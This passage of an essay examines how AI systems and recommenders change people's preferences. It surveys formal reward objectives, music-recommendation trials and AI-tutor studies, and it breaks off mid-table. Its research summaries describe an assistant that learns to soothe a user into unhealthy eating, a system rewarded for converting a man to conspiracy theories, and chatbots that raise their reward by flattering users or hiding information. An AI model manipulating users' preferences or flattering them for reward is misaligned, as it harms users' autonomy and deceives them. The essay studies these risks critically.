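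Being spoilt, like the child in Dewey's example, is worse than having an expensive taste. A spoilt child comes to expect people and things to satisfy his whims, seeks out situations where they do, and copes badly when he has to persevere. An aunt who takes her niece to the opera may give her an expensive taste, but she needn't spoil her, especially if she shows her how to queue for cheap seats.

Poker takes skill. Suppose a student learns to calculate odds and read opponents, moves from small tables to bigger ones as Rawls would predict, and enjoys it more than anything he has done. Two years later he has lost his savings, failed his exams and sleeps four hours a night. He plays better than he used to, but he can do less in the rest of his life. His skill may make the harm worse, because a player who is improving has some reason to think that next month will go better. A friend who taught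 him the game and urged him to set a weekly limit hasn't wronged him, but a gambling site that offered him a bonus each time he tried to close his account would have wronged him.

### Who decides which capabilities count

Each of these verdicts relies on a view about what is worth being able to do. Robeyns insists that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves. People can have the capability to commit murder, and some capabilities, such as riding a unicycle, may be trivial. Somebody therefore has to decide which capabilities to support.

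Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten central areas, including health, practical reason and play, in which a just society guarantees everyone a minimum. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she deliberately gives no comprehensive account of value, so that people with different religions and philosophies can accept the list. The list isn't meant to settle choices between particular pursuits, such as whether a girl should learn the violin or the guitar.

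Sen refused to fix a list of capabilities and thought the people concerned should decide which ones matter and how much, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. They needn't agree on everything. Suppose four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as a unit of health. They would all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. If a unit of health counts as 1, even the person who values literacy most scores these combinations at 2.5 and 2. The poker player's parents and his friends from the card room may likewise disagree about how much the game is worth but all agree that it isn't worth his health and his degree.

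Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure can't avoid perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people want. The procedure treats deliberation as valuable, although nobody reached that conclusion through the deliberation it requires. Like Pettigrew's averages, it also leaves open whether the student in the cult should decide by his old values or his new ones.

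So the test does assume an ideal of the good life, in which understanding, range and choice are valuable. A devout woman who thinks obedience is better than choosing could fairly object that the test reflects the tastes of people who like universities. The ideal is easier to defend if it covers only what people need whatever else they want. Rawls included liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and self-respect among these needs. The devout woman also needs her health, and she would need to be able to leave if her elders turned out to be frauds. Anyone who gives her a taste that destroys such things owes her a very good reason. If the test covers only these needs, a music teacher can't use it to judge whether her pupil's evenings were better spent on quartets than on football.

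## Formal rules for AI systems that change preferences

A piano teacher who sees her pupil is miserable can change her plans without first defining misery. Engineers who train an AI system usually need a score for it to raise, often a measure of how well it satisfies its users. The system can score well by giving people what they want or by changing them so that they want something easier to supply.

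In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

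### Permissible change and blocked change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new field, Preference Science, to study how AI systems change what people want. They distinguished preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They proposed telling these apart by looking at people's preferences about what they prefer, which are much like second-order desires, and about how their preferences form. For example, a drinker may want to lose his taste for whisky but object to losing it through subliminal messages.

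An AI system would first have to find out what a person's preferences are. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can infer both what a person prefers and how rational she is from her behavior without making normative assumptions. A man who eats cake every night may love cake, or he may wish he could resist it. Franklin and colleagues leave it to society to draw the line between acceptable and abusive preference change.

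In 2023 Nora Ammann argued in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. She thinks legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the change herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann contrasts two people who come to love jazz. One is a man who works at it until he loves it, like Callard's music student, and the other is a woman who acquires the taste after a cult subjects her to drugs and pressure. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps supplying videos about it, and Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

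Ordering AI systems to leave people's values as they are would violate the duty not to block change. An assistant that suggests hobbies based only on what a man already values may keep him from finding out that he would love something else. Ammann argues that this can wrong him, because people have often been mistaken about what matters and need the freedom to change their minds. She offers self-determination as a starting point, though it would need some adjustment for an eight-year-old learning the piano.

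### A reward function that changes with the user

Engineers often describe a decision problem by its possible states, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change along with everything else. In their model, the rule

*P*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

gives the probability of what comes next, where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action, and θ is the user's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*θ is the score that someone in state θ would give to a step. Since the same person may score the same action differently in March and in June, the designers have to choose whose score counts.

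Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose for AI systems that can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure +100. Over three steps, the scores he gives at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes this total therefore converts him.

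| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Converting Bob pays off by the third step |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Converting Bob pays off in a single step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The people he would have become without the system | The system may not help him improve on that course |
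| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | There may be little left for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The user at the present step only | Clickbait pays now and costs trust later |
| Privileged reward | A version of the user that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Often only inaction passes |

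Some of these resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that add up clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished answers, which is more like final reward. A chatbot trained this way can earn more reward by flattering people or hiding information from them.

A system that serves the user's initial preferences can still change the user, even though this approach may look safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will urge him to write. He becomes a poet, hates it, and scores every later step at −10, while the system continues to serve an ambition he no longer has.

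Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, the reluctant boy gives the first lesson −100 and the pianist he becomes gives the later ones +100. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would send the boy to his lesson, so a designer can't tell which objective to use from the numbers alone.

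### Why unanimous improvement favours doing nothing

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to avoid choosing between a person's selves. A policy, meaning a plan for what the system does in each situation, is acceptable only if

*EU*θ(policy) ≥ *EU*θ(doing nothing) for every θ that the user could reach

where *EU*θ is the total score that a user in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the designers pick one that they can't improve for one version of the user without making it worse for another.

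Doing nothing always passes because the rule compares each policy with doing nothing. Any other policy fails if even one possible version of the user would prefer that the system had done nothing. Bob's original self objects to conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes in his case. But the rule ignores how likely a version is and how it would come about. If a system could make a pop listener despise jazz, even if only by brainwashing her, the rule would forbid teaching her to enjoy jazz because the version of her who despises it would object. Carroll and colleagues say that when no useful action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is good advice about conspiracy theories, but applying the same standard to education would close most schools.

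### Four constraints on a jazz lesson

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people, and they propose limits on how. They treat preferences as layered, from passing wants through goals and commitments to values. They argue that a system should try to raise the user's estimated wellbeing over a whole course of events, τ, but use only policies that satisfy five constraints. They give formulas for four of these.

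Suppose a woman who listens to pop tells a music system that she would like to understand jazz, and the system spends four months teaching her. The numbers in this example are invented.

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of her preferences:

Σ γᵗ*D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε₁

*D* measures how far the layers disagree in her present situation, *s*, which now includes her beliefs. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε₁ is the most conflict the designers allow. In the first month, she would spend 10% of her listening time on jazz if she followed her passing wants and 40% if she followed her goal of understanding it, a gap of 0.3. If the lessons reduce the gap to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0, the total with γ = 1 is 0.6. If the system does nothing, the gap stays at 0.3 and the total is 1.2. Setting ε₁ to 1 would therefore permit the lessons but not inaction.

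However, the system could also reduce the total to 0.3 by persuading her after the first month that she never really cared about jazz. Alice's assistant did much the same with her wish to be healthy. The formula measures the conflict that remains, regardless of which layer changed to reduce it.

Reflective endorsement requires that she not regret the whole process too much at the end, which is time *T*:

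regret(τ, θ at time *T*) ≤ ε₂

After two months she is bored and scores her regret at 6 out of 10, but after four she is enjoying herself and scores it at 1. With a limit of 3, the lessons fail if the designers ask her after two months and pass if they ask after four. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the date and suggest that designers could require endorsement over a longer period. A longer period would not help a hostage whose kidnappers have made her adore them, since she may have no regrets in any month.

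Epistemic integrity forbids a system to make factual errors worse:

expected error(*b*ₜ₊₁) ≤ error(*b*ₜ) for every belief *b* that shapes her preferences

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will come to enjoy jazz, but the true figure for people like her is 60%, so she is off by 40 points. If the system tells her the truth, her error disappears. If it lies and convinces her that the chance is 95%, she is off by only 35 points, so the rule permits the lie too. The rule does prevent systems from making people more mistaken, but it is weaker than a duty to be honest.

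Kanwal and Tran call their constraint on preserved options "empowerment under uncertainty" and describe it only in words. The less sure the system is about what the listener wants, the more it should favour actions that keep her able to shape her own future. In computer science, empowerment usually measures how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next. Kanwal and Tran think it must also cover her ability to form new beliefs and preferences, but they don't say how to measure that. It would at least mean keeping her pop songs easy to find.

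### A human teacher or nobody at all

The formula for bounded influence compares the listener with what she would have been like under some other arrangement, called the baseline:

Δₜ = distance between her average θₜ with the system and her average θₜ under the baseline

Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ in every period

The designers set *B*, the budget for total influence, and δ, the limit on influence in any one period. Let θ be the jazz listener's liking for jazz on a scale from 0 to 10. It starts at 1 and stays there if nobody teaches her.

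| Month | No teaching | Human teacher | AI system | System's gap from no teaching | System's gap from human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 3 |

With *B* at 5 and δ at 2, the system fails badly if the baseline is no teaching and passes easily if the baseline is a human teacher, even though it does the same thing to the woman in both cases. Under the teacher baseline, a system that left her taste alone would break the limit on influence, because it would differ from the teacher by 1, 2, 4 and 5 points, or 12 in total.

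Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. That is sensible, but human tutors vary. An inspiring one might have taken the listener to 9, and using a cult recruiter as the baseline would permit a great deal of influence. A company that picks its own baseline has an interest in choosing one that its product already satisfies. Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is the wrong baseline when a person's current course is harmful, as in addiction. A smoker left alone will probably keep smoking, so helping her quit would count as a large influence.

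The arithmetic also has problems. If the listener's liking stays at 7, it remains 6 points above what it would have been without teaching, so each month uses another 6 points of the budget even though her taste has stopped changing. Any lasting taste therefore eventually exhausts the budget. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δₜ measures her distance from the baseline, not her change since the previous month, so she would break the limit even if she took ten years to reach 7. Because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to raise or lower a person's liking by four points would appear to have no influence.

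Researchers already have to choose baselines when they run experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked to an AI model with people who got static cards. This comparison measures the AI's effect relative to the cards, but not its whole effect on someone who would otherwise have read nothing.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they don't specify the layers of preference, how to measure conflict or regret, which distance to use, where to set the limits, what the baseline is or how to estimate factual error. A system also can't observe people's preferences or beliefs, so it has to infer them from what people do and say. The verdicts in the jazz example depended on invented answers to all of these questions. With a budget of 20 and a δ of 7, the lessons would have passed under both baselines. Kanwal and Tran regard such choices as partly moral,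 and researchers have not settled the moral part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Most of these rules guard against too much change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the opposite danger, in which an assistant learns what a person valued in the past and keeps pulling her back towards it. For a single user,

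d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for her values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would suit her social surroundings. The assistant pulls with strength α and updates its picture at rate λ, while she learns from her surroundings at rate *w*. If those surroundings change at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind them by

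*v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*)

With the default settings in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, α and λ are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, which puts the user 40*v* behind, compared with 20*v* without the assistant's pull. The lag grows with α, so in this model any fixed amount of pull puts her further behind. They propose that the assistant weaken its pull when the user is far out of step with her surroundings, and update its picture of her faster.

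Some evidence suggests that current models rely on outdated information about people's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether AI models correctly identify a user's preferences after events in her life have changed them. All 25 leading models tested were less accurate about changed preferences than unchanged ones, and they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong options. These results do not show that the models push users back toward their old preferences.

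It is harder to say whether catching up with one's surroundings is good. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, though they say they are not making an ethical claim. For the lonely student in the cult's house, *E* would be the cult's values. An assistant that kept reminding him of what he used to care about would slow his conversion, and most people would be glad of it. The proposed remedy would weaken the effect of those reminders just when his values were furthest from the cult's.

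An assistant that updates quickly also risks following changes that mean nothing. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, favours systems that keep learning about each user, but says they must distinguish lasting preferences from passing noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgements shift over time. Developers need to know why a person's answers changed, because they can give her later answers more weight if she has thought further, but need methods that tolerate noise if she is answering partly at random.

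Developers could collect better evidence by following users for longer. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends tracking how people change, including whether they lose skills, and using the results as constraints on training or as rewards. Rewards would bring back the problem with Alice's assistant. If a system scores higher when users report fewer regrets, it can raise its score by changing users so that they regret nothing. A constraint weakens this incentive, because reducing regret further once it is within the limit doesn't raise the score.

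## Recommender systems designed to broaden taste

Some researchers have tried to broaden people's tastes on purpose with recommender systems, software that chooses what to show someone and in what order. The owners of the music feed, by contrast, never planned where its listener's taste would go.

Commercial recommenders mostly predict what a person will click on, or how long she will listen, and put the items with the highest predictions first. Suppose a pop fan skips the first two jazz songs in her feed. The software predicts that she will skip the next one too and stops playing jazz. That prediction is probably right, but she never finds out whether she would have liked jazz after a month of hearing it. A system designed to broaden her taste would play an easier jazz song the following week, since people often come to like unfamiliar music after hearing more of it.

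In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg and his colleagues proposed recommenders for "self-actualization", a psychologists' term for realising one's potential. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) reports that they wanted such systems to support people in "developing, exploring, and understanding their own unique tastes", and to help them decide instead of deciding for them. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), they also did not want people simply to choose the easiest option.

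### Trading liking against distance

A simple way to broaden what someone hears is to give unfamiliar songs a bonus:

score = *w* × predicted liking + (1 − *w*) × distance from her past choices

Predicted liking is the chance that she will like the song. Distance also runs from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on liking. With invented numbers, a pop fan's system might score three songs like this:

| Song | Predicted liking | Distance | Score, *w* = 0.8 | Score, *w* = 0.6 | Score, *w* = 0.3 |
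|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pop single | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.74** | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Jazz ballad | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| Free jazz | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.48 | **0.69** |

The system ranks the pop single first when *w* is 0.8 and the ballad first when *w* is 0.6. When *w* is 0.3, it plays her free jazz, which she has only a one-in-five chance of liking.

A recommender designed to broaden taste has to measure how far a new song is from what a listener already plays. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) describe how Spotify does this in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Its software learns from more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, and gives nearby positions to songs that people often put together. It represents a listener's taste as the average position of the songs she has played, and can compare any new song with that average.

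Distance has no direction, however. Gregorian chant may be as far from pop as free jazz is, and would then earn the same bonus, so the formula could send her somewhere different every day. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, avoided this by asking each person to choose a genre. Their tool scores only songs from that genre:

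score = *w* × match with her present taste + (1 − *w*) × match with typical songs of the genre

She sets *w* herself with a slider. A chart shows her how the genre, her own taste and the recommended songs compare on qualities such as energy and danceability.

Designers can also add a diversity term, which compares the songs in a list with each other to keep near-copies from filling it. Many systems explore by occasionally playing a song when they can't yet predict how the listener will react. But a company may do this only to improve its predictions, in which case a few skips are enough to end the experiment.

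Explanations may make people more willing to try songs outside their usual tastes. *Let Me Introduce You* tested introductions to such songs, and attributed their effect to listeners becoming absorbed in a story and thinking more about the song. Goals can matter too. *RS4Good* describes a study in which people's stated goal, either "Broaden Horizons" or "Discover the Unexplored", influenced what they intended to read.

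### Wider listening on Spotify

Someone can play more kinds of music without coming to like them, or come to like them without noticing more in the music. The largest study measures what people play, because streaming companies can easily count it.

Anderson and colleagues analysed listening by more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. They distinguished between songs that people had searched for or saved and songs that came from radio stations or Spotify's own playlists. Nearly everyone chose more varied music than they heard through recommendations. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had moved from recommended music towards their own collections.

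This doesn't show that recommendations narrow people's listening, because people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something new. Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomised test on 540,000 users of the free service, but it compared ways of ordering songs and did not test what varied listening does to people. Ordering songs by similarity to a person's taste, instead of by popularity, raised the number of songs played by 26% among people with narrow tastes and 10% among people with broad ones. A company that counts only this week's plays therefore has a reason to recommend more of the same.

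A streaming service may have a long-term commercial reason to broaden its listeners' tastes. Among equally active Spotify users, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those with the narrowest. On the free service, they were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. But keen music lovers may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions, in which case broadening other people's listening would not make those people stay.

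### Trials with unfamiliar genres

In an earlier study, Liang and Willemsen found that people explored further from their usual taste if the slider started further away, but they tested this in only one session. Their 2022 trial had four sessions over six weeks. Of the 338 people who completed the first two, 251 completed all four. Each person chose a genre, most often classical, and first received a playlist that leaned either towards her own taste (*w* = 0.8) or towards typical songs of the genre (*w* = 0.2).

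The first playlist slightly affected where people set the slider in the second session, but not in later ones. By the end, people's most-played songs on Spotify had moved 0.034 closer to the chosen genre, on a scale where most distances lay between 0 and 1. Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether their tool caused this. The songs had moved further among people whose first playlist was more typical of the genre, which is better evidence because the playlists were randomly assigned. However, the researchers had paid everyone to listen to the playlists, so some of the change may only reflect that listening. Satisfaction with the playlists did not rise over the weeks, and nobody checked whether the change lasted after the trial.

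*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed to lead people to a new genre in small steps. The software links each song to its ten nearest neighbours, then finds chains of songs from a person's favourites to the genre she has chosen. Because there is no way to tell in advance which chain she will enjoy, each starts with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike, which puts her estimated chance of enjoying it at 1/2. If she likes a song, that chain's estimate rises to 2/3. A chain whose next song is half as similar gets half a like, which raises its estimate to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The software then favours promising chains while still trying some uncertain ones.

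Thirty people began the experiment and 21 finished. They had up to 14 days to hear six sets of 20 songs. Of those who finished, six went straight to the new genre, eight followed gradual chains of songs that did not adapt to their reactions, and seven followed gradual chains that did. At the end, people in the two gradual groups rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who went straight to it. They also liked 34% of the songs they heard from the genre, compared with 12%. Adapting to people's reactions seemed to help a little more, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

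These are large differences, but the comparison group had only six people, and some participants worked for the music video company that supplied the data. The result also seems hard to reconcile with Liang and Willemsen's finding that participants who chose a distant genre were more satisfied with typical songs than with songs close to their own taste. The two trials may not conflict, though, because every song in Liang and Willemsen's playlists came from the new genre, whereas Nonnemaker and colleagues started people outside it. Nonnemaker and colleagues did not report whether the new affinity lasted.

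*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports a 12-week trial that recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not keen listeners to electronic music. The researchers analysed results for 94 of them. Participants received no recommendations for the first four weeks, then heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard a different electronic genre each day, while the other heard only trance. The recommendations then stopped for the last four weeks.

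Right after the month of listening, people were slightly more open to hearing electronic music regularly. A month later, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Many had said at the start that they would happily listen for an hour twice a week, which left little room for improvement. In a reaction-time test, their associations with the names of electronic genres became more neutral rather than more positive. When asked at the end, people said they appreciated the music more than they used to, but they were relying on memory, and the study had no comparison group that went without the mixes.

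Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each mix, people could open a playlist of the full songs for no extra pay. Typically 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with nine in the trance group, even though the varied group tended to like its mixes less. A system that maximised liking would therefore have chosen trance every day, and fewer people would have explored further.

The varied group also learned something about the music. At the start, 79% disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments, but only about half did afterwards. They also came to see the genre as more varied than the trance group did. Porcaro et al. (2022), in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, had concluded from focus groups that varied recommendations can make people aware of nuances in unfamiliar music. But someone may believe that electronic music has many styles without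 being able to tell two of them apart, and none of these trials tested that ability with a blind comparison.

### Telling the app what to play

A woman who wants to enjoy jazz may still click on pop whenever she is tired. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate such second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that is weak evidence of those desires. He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, and he favours systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

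Large platforms have begun to give users some control over recommendations. In March 2026 Spotify announced Taste Profile, which shows listeners how the company sees their taste and lets them correct it in their own words. The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) reports that the feature would start with paying listeners in New Zealand. By September, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), eligible paying listeners could describe what they wanted to hear next. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* also describes a feature that builds playlists from a written request, and a way to stop particular songs, such as a child's favourites, from influencing recommendations.

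The jazz-curious woman can now state her goal, which a system that only counts clicks would miss. But Spotify's examples are upbeat songs for marathon training and news podcasts for the commute, which serve wants people already have. Its help page, *Taste Profile*, explains that the feature affects only recommendations on the app's home screen and can't apply rules such as "never show". A man who never wants to hear his ex-wife's favourite band again can use Taste Profile to ask for less of it, but not to ban it.

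Instagram's controls let people steer their recommendations only towards goals that the company has chosen to offer. In June 2026 the company extended a feature called Your Algorithm to its main feed. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that people can use it to choose topics that interest them. But they can't use it to see more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026) in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Later that month the company tested more controls, which *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) criticised for ignoring some of users' biggest requests.

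### Who decides what people should learn to like

If a company decides that pop fans ought to like jazz and steers them toward it, they can fairly object that this is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own benefit. They opened the app to hear songs they enjoy and didn't ask the company to change their taste.

The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral, because some song has to come first. Ordering songs by popularity favours hits, and ordering them by similarity favours the kind of music a person already liked. Human editors' choices aren't neutral either. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that editors' and algorithms' recommendations can have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending on the listener. French radio stations usually repeated songs more than streaming users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

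*Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) took this reply much further. It argued that recommenders already influence people's moral development to the extent that they influence choices, so designers should build "eudaemonic" systems (from the Greek word for flourishing) that guide people towards the best lives for them. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Like a parent, a company that can't avoid influencing taste still needs a good reason for the direction it picks, and few people would trust a streaming service to know the best life for them.

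A better answer is to let the listener pick the direction, as in the studies by Liang and Willemsen and by Nonnemaker and colleagues. Designers still influence the choice. Liang and Willemsen listed 13 genres with the most unfamiliar first, because their earlier study had found that this order led people to choose genres further from their usual tastes. That seems harmless, since everyone could see the whole list and had signed up to explore.

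Most people who open a music app have not asked to have their taste broadened, and many will never touch the settings, so the company has to choose a default for them. It could reasonably play an unfamiliar song now and then, say why, and stop if the listener asks. At worst she skips a few songs, and she might discover something that recommendations based on her past clicks would have missed. Withholding the pop songs she asked for would be different, even if she ended up loving jazz.

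## AI tutors and coaches judged by the tests

AI tutors and coaches can change what people want in more ways than a music feed can, because they set tasks, answer questions and comment on how people did. A girl who learns algebra from a chatbot may come to enjoy algebra, but she may also come to expect every answer within seconds and lose patience with problems that take an hour. Most trials of AI tutors measure only whether pupils get better marks.

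### A tutor that few students used

In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland tested a study assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, before deciding whether to offer it to every student. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Researchers randomly picked half of the instructors to add the assistant to their course websites, where it answered questions using the course materials. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course. Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. It lowered participation on the course website, which included discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. Falls of that size would take an average student to about the 36th percentile for grades and the 18th for participation.

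Another draft of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a smaller loss of 0.29 in grades across all the courses, which was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for others.

The education professor Brendan Bartanen thinks the evidence does not support many of the paper's main claims. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that around 40% of those had just one session. He would have expected such a rarely used tool to have no measurable effect. Rough arithmetic supports him. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, each of them would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations for the overall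 average to fall by 0.37, which is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

Bartanen argues that if the effect is real, access must have affected students in some way other than through their use of the assistant. Perhaps some instructors set fewer online quizzes because they expected the assistant to help, which would lower recorded participation even if students studied as much as before. With only 15 instructors in each group, the groups may also have differed by chance in how strictly they marked. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) quotes the university's provost as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study", and reports that the university is still holding back the wider release.

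The trial gives better evidence of what students wanted from the assistant. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Instructors could switch on a mode that guided students towards an answer instead of supplying it, but only two instructors had it on at the end of term. So the trial mostly tested a service that gave answers, which seems to be what the few students who used it wanted.

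Jing Liu also studied Goblins, a mathematics website that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use during the 2025–26 school year. Its AI tutor helped them step by step in text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. This is a correlation, and pupils who practised regularly may already have been keener on mathematics.

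Half the pupils reached two problems a week, which is unusually high for educational software. Liu thinks this was partly because they could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher, which "made the students want to use it". But a pupil can want to talk to the cartoon without wanting to do mathematics, and we can't tell which she wants from the number of problems she solves.

### Tutors that hold back answers

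If students mostly ask for answers, designers can build a tutor that doesn't give them. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils used Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set it to coach pupils rather than answer for them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low add that these gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice, so the chatbot may have contributed little. According to news reports summarised by EdWorkingPapers, pupils rarely engaged with the tutor and largely stopped using it when it withheld answers.

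A tutor can slow pupils down without discouraging them. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County. Some got help from an AI tutor called Numi, while others used the same practice software without it. The pupils with Numi attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. According to The Hechinger Report, pupils without the tutor saw a worked example after each mistake, which they could skim and forget, whereas Numi took them through the mistake step by step. On a test a week later, pupils who had used Numi and also had to master each skill before moving on had learned slightly more.

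Restricting help can also reduce learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study a textbook for an exam and paid them for good results. Some could also use an AI tutor throughout, and others could use it only after a period of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to wait. These students had a reason to learn the material, but a thirteen-year-old in a remedial class may not.

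Other trials also report higher marks. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group that revised as usual.

A trial with nearly 800 high-school students in Taiwan suggests that a tutor can increase both effort and learning by choosing better problems. All the students learned Python with the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half followed a fixed series of problems, and software adjusted the difficulty for the other half. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), students with adjusted problems spent about an hour on each part of the course, compared with half an hour or less for the rest. AEI's *AI works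 in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the group with adjusted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without devices. So extra time in an app isn't necessarily wasted or a sign that the user is hooked.

### Interest after the tool has gone

A good piano teacher hopes her pupil will keep playing after the lessons end. Trials that take an AI tutor away and then measure interest, curiosity or voluntary study are hard to find, and the closest experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

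*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults online. Some worked on a series of problems with an AI assistant that would give complete answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

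| Experiment | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
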